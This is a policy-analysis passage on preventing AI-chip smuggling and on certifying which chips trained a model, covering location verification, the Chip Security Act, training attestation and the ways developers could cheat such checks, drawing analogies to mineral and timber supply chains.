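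One remedy would be to hold the last recorded owner liable for any missing chip. Suppose a reseller in Singapore registers 500 chips and secretly sells 200. All 500 remain under its name, so if an inspector asks for one of the 200, the reseller has to produce it or pay a penalty. An honest reseller would therefore make sure its buyer accepted the chips in the registry. A dishonest reseller could be a shell company with no assets and could vanish, as Global Plywood did, unless it had to pay a deposit before receiving the chips.

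A registry would also help investigators distinguish smuggled chips from legal ones in China. The US government now allows some sales there of the H200, a fairly advanced Nvidia chip. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, argue that these sales help Chinese firms make up for a shortage of computing power in the short term. Because some H200s are now sold legally in China, finding one in a data centre there is no longer evidence of smuggling by itself, and investigators have to compare its serial number with the licensed sales.

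### Inspections and random return requests

Avellar and Grunewald compare checks on export documents to chain-of-custody tracing for commodities, and rate their effectiveness as low. An auditor could follow a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping records and warehouse logs. But documents can be false, and following every chip through the resellers would be unmanageable. The checks work mainly against companies that sell directly to a prohibited customer.

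On-site inspections provide much better evidence if the inspector knows what should be there. US export filings show how many chips a company has received in total, but not how many are in a given building now. Only certain approved data centres must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. The Super Micro case also gives inspectors good reason to check visitors' credentials, look for altered labels and confirm that the equipment works. The most reliable test is to switch on a chip and use its key to verify its identity.

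A cheaper option is to have owners send chips in for inspection instead of sending inspectors out. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give their owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. An owner whose chips were already in China would struggle to deliver them in time. BIS could lend a substitute while it examined each chip. Data centres already replace faulty chips, and in one American fleet of 1,056 restricted chips, staff replaced about 0.45% a year.

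Random selection makes this effective against large diversions. If a company has smuggled 1,000 of its 10,000 chips, 30 random requests have a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip. If it has smuggled only 100, the chance falls to 26%. Embassy staff would need training to recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

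### Measuring distance by signal delay

A location check based on signal delay does not require anyone to move. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with its secret key, and the server times the exchange. Because no signal travels faster than light, the chip's distance from the server has an upper limit:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

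Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply two milliseconds after contacting a chip, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, so it cannot be in mainland China. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, which reduces the realistic limit to about 200 kilometres.

A slow reply proves much less, because congestion can delay it just as distance can. A regulator also has to allow for ordinary network delays, and every extra millisecond it accepts means the chip could be further away. A reply that takes 20 milliseconds could come from a chip 2,000 kilometres from the server on a direct fibre line.

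The method can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to a CSET figure reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in. The chip must also be running and connected to a network, so the method cannot follow it in a crate or a warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could manipulate network routes or gain control of the servers that do the timing.

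Someone with physical access to a chip could also extract its key and use another device to impersonate it. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware instead of by a key. Their method recognised the same chip with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

The method's main attraction is its low cost. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, even the highest annual figure would buy only about 400 chips. IAPS, Grunewald's own institute, also describes the method as fairly cheap in *Location Verification for AI Chips*. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, from September 2026, more cautiously describes the cost as feasible but "non-trivial".

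CSET judges methods by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and signal-delay checks meet all four. It disagrees with Avellar and Grunewald most clearly about asking owners to send in chips.

| Check | What it can establish | Main weakness | Avellar and Grunewald's rating | CSET's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export papers | Who was supposed to receive the chips | Forgery and resale | Low | Not one of the methods compared |
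| On-site inspection | Which chips are in a building that day | Cost and staged equipment | High | Meets all four criteria |
| Video inspection | What a camera shows of the building | Staged or AI-generated footage | Medium | Not secure enough |
| Random return request | That the owner could produce a chip in time | Replicas and swapped serial numbers | High | Not secure enough |
| Signal delay | That a running chip is within a certain distance | Says nothing about the user | High | Meets all four criteria |

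CSET compared the two methods it accepts, physical inspections and signal-delay checks, in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Physical inspections never found more smuggled chips per dollar than signal-delay checks. CSET therefore recommends signal-delay checks as the main system, with inspectors investigating suspicious results. It expects the system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but not to stop it, and says the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

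CSET also recommends that a single body track where each chip should be, however often it changes hands, and that an independent operator certified by BIS run the servers. An independent operator would avoid a conflict of interest like the one in mineral tagging, because a chip designer that ran the system would be checking its own customers.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips ("neoclouds") to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. It gave no start date and did not say what happens to customers who refuse. The tool is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), and Voltgrid News reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips. The tool's signed reports work only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips.

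### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location check for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the approved version, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism". This could be a signal-delay check or periodic on-site audits. Within the same year, Commerce would also have to issue a rule requiring companies to report signs of tampering and any chips whose location they cannot confirm.

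Congress was close to passing the bill in early December 2026. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval three bills needed to join the package, and that the text was due within days. The March deadlines could still change until the text appears.

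The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Engineers have built a basic version of the tracking for the H100, and Nvidia's decision to make its own tool compulsory makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for newer chips.

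Nvidia has also warned against backdoors and kill switches. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that nothing in the text may be read as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that disables a chip outside a set area. That answers the fear of remote shutdown, but foreign buyers may dislike being tracked at all. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged location tracking and remote shutdown in one of its chips (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). CAIS Action Fund argues, however, that reliable checks would let BIS approve more exports, because officials would no longer have to choose between broad restrictions and large-scale smuggling.

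Rehman, who supports tracking but has no legal background, thinks the bill is too weak. Periodic inspections need not be random, so a company might have time to prepare for them. The bill also allows Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, but doesn't require it to. Without such a record, an inspector may not know which chips should be in the building.

### Chips that never leave the building

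A more basic objection is that a chip's location is weak evidence of who benefits from it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore might serve an American company's local customers or an intermediary with ties to China.

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia has 10,000 registered chips, all present and passing their location checks. A Chinese company rents 4,000 of them through a local reseller, trains a model over the internet and downloads the weights. The company has used the chips without moving them. Minerals have no close counterpart, because a smelter cannot use ore that stays in Rubaya.

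The Commerce Department addressed this gap on 16 November 2026 with a rule on third-party data centres. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule is meant to make it harder for companies based in countries of concern to train advanced models on US chips. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by people in countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires new licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees an unusually high risk of diversion. Companies with sales under way have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get these licences.

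Commerce issued the rule without first asking for public comments. Nvidia says it will apply the remote-access provisions worldwide and supports a law to give them a firmer legal basis.

The new duty resembles due diligence on minerals and has a similar weakness. A check of corporate records can uncover a hidden owner before a contract begins, but not who uses the chips six months later. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors also examine how much computing capacity a cloud provider allocates to each customer. They give this untested method a medium rating for effectiveness. The auditor would depend on the provider's usage records, and the provider has an interest in keeping a customer who rents 4,000 chips.

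## Certifying which chips trained an AI model

A chip registry can show who held an AI chip at a given time, but not what the chip was computing. Compute provenance requires both. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that this rule and similar ones elsewhere rely on figures that developers report themselves. A certificate would let someone else check those figures.

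### What the certificate would state

To establish compute provenance, a certificate would have to make four statements:

1. These weights came from this training run.
2. The run took place on these chips.
3. This party held the chips at the time.
4. No undeclared computation went into the model.

The last statement is the hardest to support. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the problem into checking declared uses of chips and ruling out undeclared ones. Undeclared work could happen in a hidden data centre or on known chips whose owner conceals their use. They add that the system is about as strong as its weakest check, because a cheat will try to evade that one.

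Software engineers already sign records of how they built a model. The records proposed in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) cover the data, the code, the start and end times, the type of chip and a hash of the finished model. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if even one number in the file changes. To certify which chips trained the model, the records would also need to identify every chip and its holder.

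### From the first hash to the final check

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) describes a design in which a developer who wants a certificate for a model publishes hashes of its training data, starting weights and architecture before training it. The developer can't swap any of these later without changing the hash, and the hashes don't reveal its secrets.

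Baker and colleagues describe how chips could sign records of their work during training if they have secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved system software. The developer labels the job as training and declares where the weights and data are in memory. The system software checks this and signs a record with a key that the developer cannot read. Each chip could also require proof that the others in its cluster follow the same rules, and the controlling processor could list the chips' identities in the record. A registry would show who holds them.

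The developer also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained weights. Once the developer can no longer alter the record, an inspector picks some stretches of training at random, repeats each one from its starting checkpoint and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the developer knew in advance which stretches would be checked, it could do only those honestly.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which applies a similar method to fine-tuning, explains that matching hashes show only that nobody has altered the stored records. Showing that the records were true when they were made requires repeating the computation. An ITSCI tag on a bag of coltan can at best show that the records are unaltered, since nobody can dig the same ore again.

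Repeating the computation requires the developer's weights and data, which are valuable secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore suggests repeating it in a data centre that both sides trust. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* similarly proposes facilities with no outside network connection.

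A dishonest developer could still try to fool the inspector. In one example from Baker and colleagues, the "training" code just copies finished weights out of the data file, so an inspector who reran it would get the same weights. A developer could also join records of two different runs, and a random sample would probably miss the join. Possible defences include verifiably random starting weights and data order, and testing every stretch for sudden jumps in the weights. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which defences would be enough.

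Even a perfect match between reported and recomputed results confirms only the calculation, because a training step should give practically the same result on a permitted chip as on a smuggled chip of the same model. Only signatures or physical measurements can connect the work to particular chips.

### What works now

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that keeps a signed record of every training step and repeats a random 1% of them. Liu and Sharma built the system and tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). In their largest test, it added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. If a developer falsifies 100 steps, a 1% check has a 63% chance of including at least one, and the chance rises to over 99% for 500 false steps.

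But the largest model trained on only two chips, and the system is meant to help researchers prove what data they used, not which chips. It also assumes that developers cannot forge or take apart a disguised program running on their own machines. That may be reasonable for academics competing on a leaderboard, but it is much less so for a government with skilled engineers.

A zero-knowledge proof would convince an inspector that a computation was correct without revealing its contents, including the model's weights. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, earlier systems could prove a single fine-tuning step on a model with 13 billion parameters in about 250 seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls limited fine-tuning the natural place to start, because only a small added part of the model changes. Proofs of individual steps can then be combined into one certificate for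 the whole run. *OVIG* (2026) still considers the proofs too demanding for routine training of large models.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues are more optimistic. They think a proof of concept for large models could be ready in about 36 months and would add 2–10% to the developer's costs. They cite an earlier estimate, from Baker and colleagues, that such proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. The 2–10% figure leaves out the cost of producing the proofs and depends partly on measurements from eight chips, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1, the model they use for comparison, was trained on 16,384. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each word. Many leading models depend on at least one of these.

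Sensors outside the chip are another option. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded the current during permitted work. A monitor then flagged anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The model had only 168 million parameters, and Kimpson did not test whether an operator could fool the monitor by adjusting the hidden training.

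Stronger hardware is further away. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. Together, these processors could sign a claim that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train, without revealing the exact number. Ansari judges that this design, on-chip metering and proofs of training all still need research and development. He cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years before enough chips have it.

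Experts disagree about whether hardware could ever satisfy rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

According to Ansari, physical inspections, cloud providers' billing records and rough measurements of power use are ready now. With these, a regulator could certify that a company rented 10,000 chips for 90 days and used a lot of electricity, but it would still have to rely on the company's own statement of which model the chips trained.

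### Could the declared chips have done the work?

Like a mine, a group of chips has a maximum output. Suppose a developer declares 10,000 permitted chips that ran for 90 days. Each can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that training used 40% of their capacity. They could then have done

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 seconds = 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

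An inspector can compare this with what the model needed. The standard estimate, which *UberWeb* (2026) uses for a range of open models, is

FLOP needed = 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or part of a word in the training data. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) explains the factor of six. For every token, each parameter takes about two operations to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how the weights should change. A model with 400 billion parameters that trained on 20.8 trillion tokens would have needed about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

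The declared chips could have done only 62% of that computation, a mismatch like that of a mine selling eight tonnes of ore for every five it can dig. At the same speed, the developer would have needed about 6,100 more chips for the same period, or the same chips for about 55 more days.

However, both sides of the comparison are uncertain. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from training, assumed that estimates of training FLOP could be wrong by 30% in either direction. Utilisation also varies, and Baker and colleagues write that about 50% is already common in training. The table shows how many undeclared chips the same evidence would imply under different assumptions.

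| Estimated need | Extra chips at 40% utilisation | Extra chips at 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,250 | None |
| 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6,100 | 2,900 |
| 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,900 | 6,700 |

The result ranges from no discrepancy to a hidden group of chips larger than the declared one. A gap of this size therefore justifies investigation but does not prove fraud. An inspector could narrow the range by timing part of the training on similar chips. The number of tokens is harder to check because an inspector cannot read it directly from the finished weights. If the developer understates it, the estimated compute requirement falls and the gap may disappear.

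Inspectors can also count chip-hours to look for secret work on declared chips. Ten thousand chips provide 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre could account for its chips' time and show that too little is left for a violation. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors assume high utilisation, so that an unusually efficient developer cannot hide spare capacity. But this can make an honest developer look guilty. If its chips reached 40% utilisation and the inspector assumes 50%, the inspector will calculate that its declared work took only 17.3 million chip-hours. The other 4.3 million, equivalent to 2,000 chips for the whole period, will look suspicious.

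The records will always leave some chip time unexplained. If they cover 95% of the chip-hours, the remaining 5% could supply about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A certificate could therefore guarantee only that undeclared computation stayed below a stated amount.

### Undeclared chips and overstated capacity

The simplest way to launder a model is to train it on hidden chips and obtain a certificate for a run on permitted ones. Signed records from known data centres cannot reveal a hidden one. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for checks between rival states, does not cover hidden data centres, though its author agrees with a reader that the system would first need trusted tracking of chips.

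To get the certificate, the developer would have to fake a record on its permitted chips, for example with code that copies in the finished weights. If the inspector's checks reliably force it to do the real training there, the hidden chips save it no work. But the developer may not need a certificate. Import laws do not cover timber that never leaves its country, which suggests that a certificate required to sell a model would not affect one that its developer uses only in secret.

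A developer can hide computation done on forbidden chips by overstating how much its permitted chips did. Suppose its 10,000 permitted chips ran at 40% utilisation, and 6,100 forbidden chips did the rest of the work. The developer can claim that the permitted chips reached 64%, and the totals will match. A sawmill does the same when it reports a false yield. The developer could also declare chips that are broken or in storage, much as smugglers can use the quota of an idle mine. Both comparisons are inferences, but they suggest that inspectors should measure how fast the chips actually run as well as count them.

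Baker and colleagues warn of the reverse trick, in which a developer exaggerates how much computing its declared work needed to hide secret training on the same chips. It could claim to have run a job more times than it did, or submit code padded with calculations that the chips never performed. They think the padded code would be the hardest of these tricks to counter.

A regulator may only need to know that a data centre is not training a leading model. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes checking for a property that ordinary use of a finished model naturally has but training a leading model cannot have. This check would rule out undeclared training of that kind without revealing the data centre's other work.

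### A run split between permitted and forbidden chips

A developer could do, for example, the first 60% of a training run on forbidden chips, then move the partly trained weights to permitted chips and declare them as the starting point. Every record after that would be true. To prevent this, a certifier can require training to start from random weights, or require a certificate for any earlier training. The EU's rule on cattle similarly covers the animals' whole lives.

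Permitted and forbidden chips in different places can also train the same model at the same time by exchanging updates over the internet. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) reports that the largest published run using one low-communication method used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train a 72.7-billion-parameter model. According to the paper, runs with about 100 times as much computation should be feasible, which would be well above the EU's threshold.

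Baker and colleagues would have chips check each other, because a cluster may contain both compliant chips and chips that report falsely. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that records all data entering and leaving the building. Its records could provide further evidence, but someone would have to check separately that the building contains no secret transmitter. Repeating the training steps would not expose a developer that declared all its data honestly and lied only about which chips did the work.

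The custody models for ore show what a certificate for a split run could claim. Each grain in a heap mixed under mass balance still came from one mine, but joint training combines the chips' results into updates to the same weights, so no part of the finished model comes only from permitted chips. A regulator could accept a statement that permitted chips did 60% of the computation. To keep out forbidden chips altogether, it has to refuse the whole model, as the EU does with a mixed batch of soy. These points follow from how the trades handle mixing and do not come from the papers on verification.

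### Who signs the certificate

A chip's maker normally decides which system software the chip will accept, so it would be an obvious certifier. Baker and colleagues warn that the maker might collude with a developer, especially one from the same country, and misstate how fast its chips are. If a chip sold as capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second can perform 1.5 × 10¹⁵, 10,000 of them have the undeclared capacity of another 5,000. Inspectors could compare the chips with known ones or take samples apart layer by layer. Petrie and colleagues want all parties to be able to inspect the security hardware.

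An operator can also corrupt the measurements a certifier relies on. In Kimpson's experiment, 340 five-second recordings of permitted work set the threshold for an alarm. Adding 18 recordings of training raised the threshold so much that the monitor missed all of one hidden training run, which took place alongside permitted work. The monitor also raised fewer false alarms than before, so the inspector had no warning. A false baseline helps a cheating operator in the same way that an inflated tree count helps a logger, because every later check relies on it.

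The Gujarat trial suggests that developers should not choose or pay their inspectors. That reform may suit AI training better than minerals, because a second inspector can repeat the same stretch of training and compare results. This is an inference that depends on the developer setting up its chips to give repeatable results. It also assumes that the authorities will act on failed checks, which a government could ignore if it wanted to protect its leading AI company.

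### Further training and imitation

Training one model from another is the closest counterpart to smelting, which hides where ore came from. If a large model is trained on forbidden chips, a second developer can use permitted chips to fine-tune it or to train a new model to imitate its answers (distillation). All four statements about the new run could be true, although most of the new model's abilities came from the forbidden one. Ansari lists fine-tuning and distillation among the known ways around compute thresholds. A certificate for the new run would therefore have to name every earlier model that supplied weights or training data. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, find that current systems cannot properly record this ancestry, because a model may derive from several models made by different organisations. Distillation is harder to trace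 than fine-tuning, because fine-tuning starts from a file whose hash an inspector can look up, while distillation needs only a collection of answers, which the developer can present as ordinary text. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls the verification of training "hollow" without credible claims about the data. Unlike smelted ore, the forbidden model still exists afterwards and can be imitated again.

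### Where the analogy fails

An auditor can compare the tonnes of ore that enter and leave a smelter, but can't learn anything about a model's training by counting copies of the model, because the weights from one run can easily be copied a million times. The auditor can instead count the hours that chips are used. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) likewise prefer to regulate hardware because, unlike data and algorithms, it is physical and access to it can be restricted.

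Chain-of-custody controls are also limited because model weights can be copied. A certificate could show who held the chips during training, but a stolen copy of the weights would have the same hash and so match the same certificate. Seizing one copy would leave any others in circulation, whereas customs officers can take a smuggled diamond off the market by seizing it.

A signed record can be much stronger than a paper tag, because a smuggler can put a genuine tag on the wrong bag, but nobody can transfer a signature on one model's hash to another model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* describes such claims as non-transferable because they apply only to the exact file. But Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a matching hash does not show that the training described in the record produced that file. If the system accepts and signs a false record, the signature protects it as well as it would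 a true one.

Requiring an exact match also has a drawback, because changing a single weight breaks the match even though the model behaves almost exactly as before. An honest company that compresses its model to run more cheaply would need a new certificate. The owner of a forbidden model could also change it slightly to keep its hash off any list of banned files. Judging by the timber laws, a regulator would do better to require a valid certificate, as the EU requires coordinates for timber, than to try to prove that each uncertified model came from forbidden chips.

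Signatures also depend on hardware and mathematics that may not stay secure. Ansari notes that security functions built into a chip can be impossible to update, so if someone breaks them, owners may have to replace the chips. Someone who steals a signing key could also produce any number of valid records until the theft is discovered, whereas a forged paper tag can pass off only one bag.
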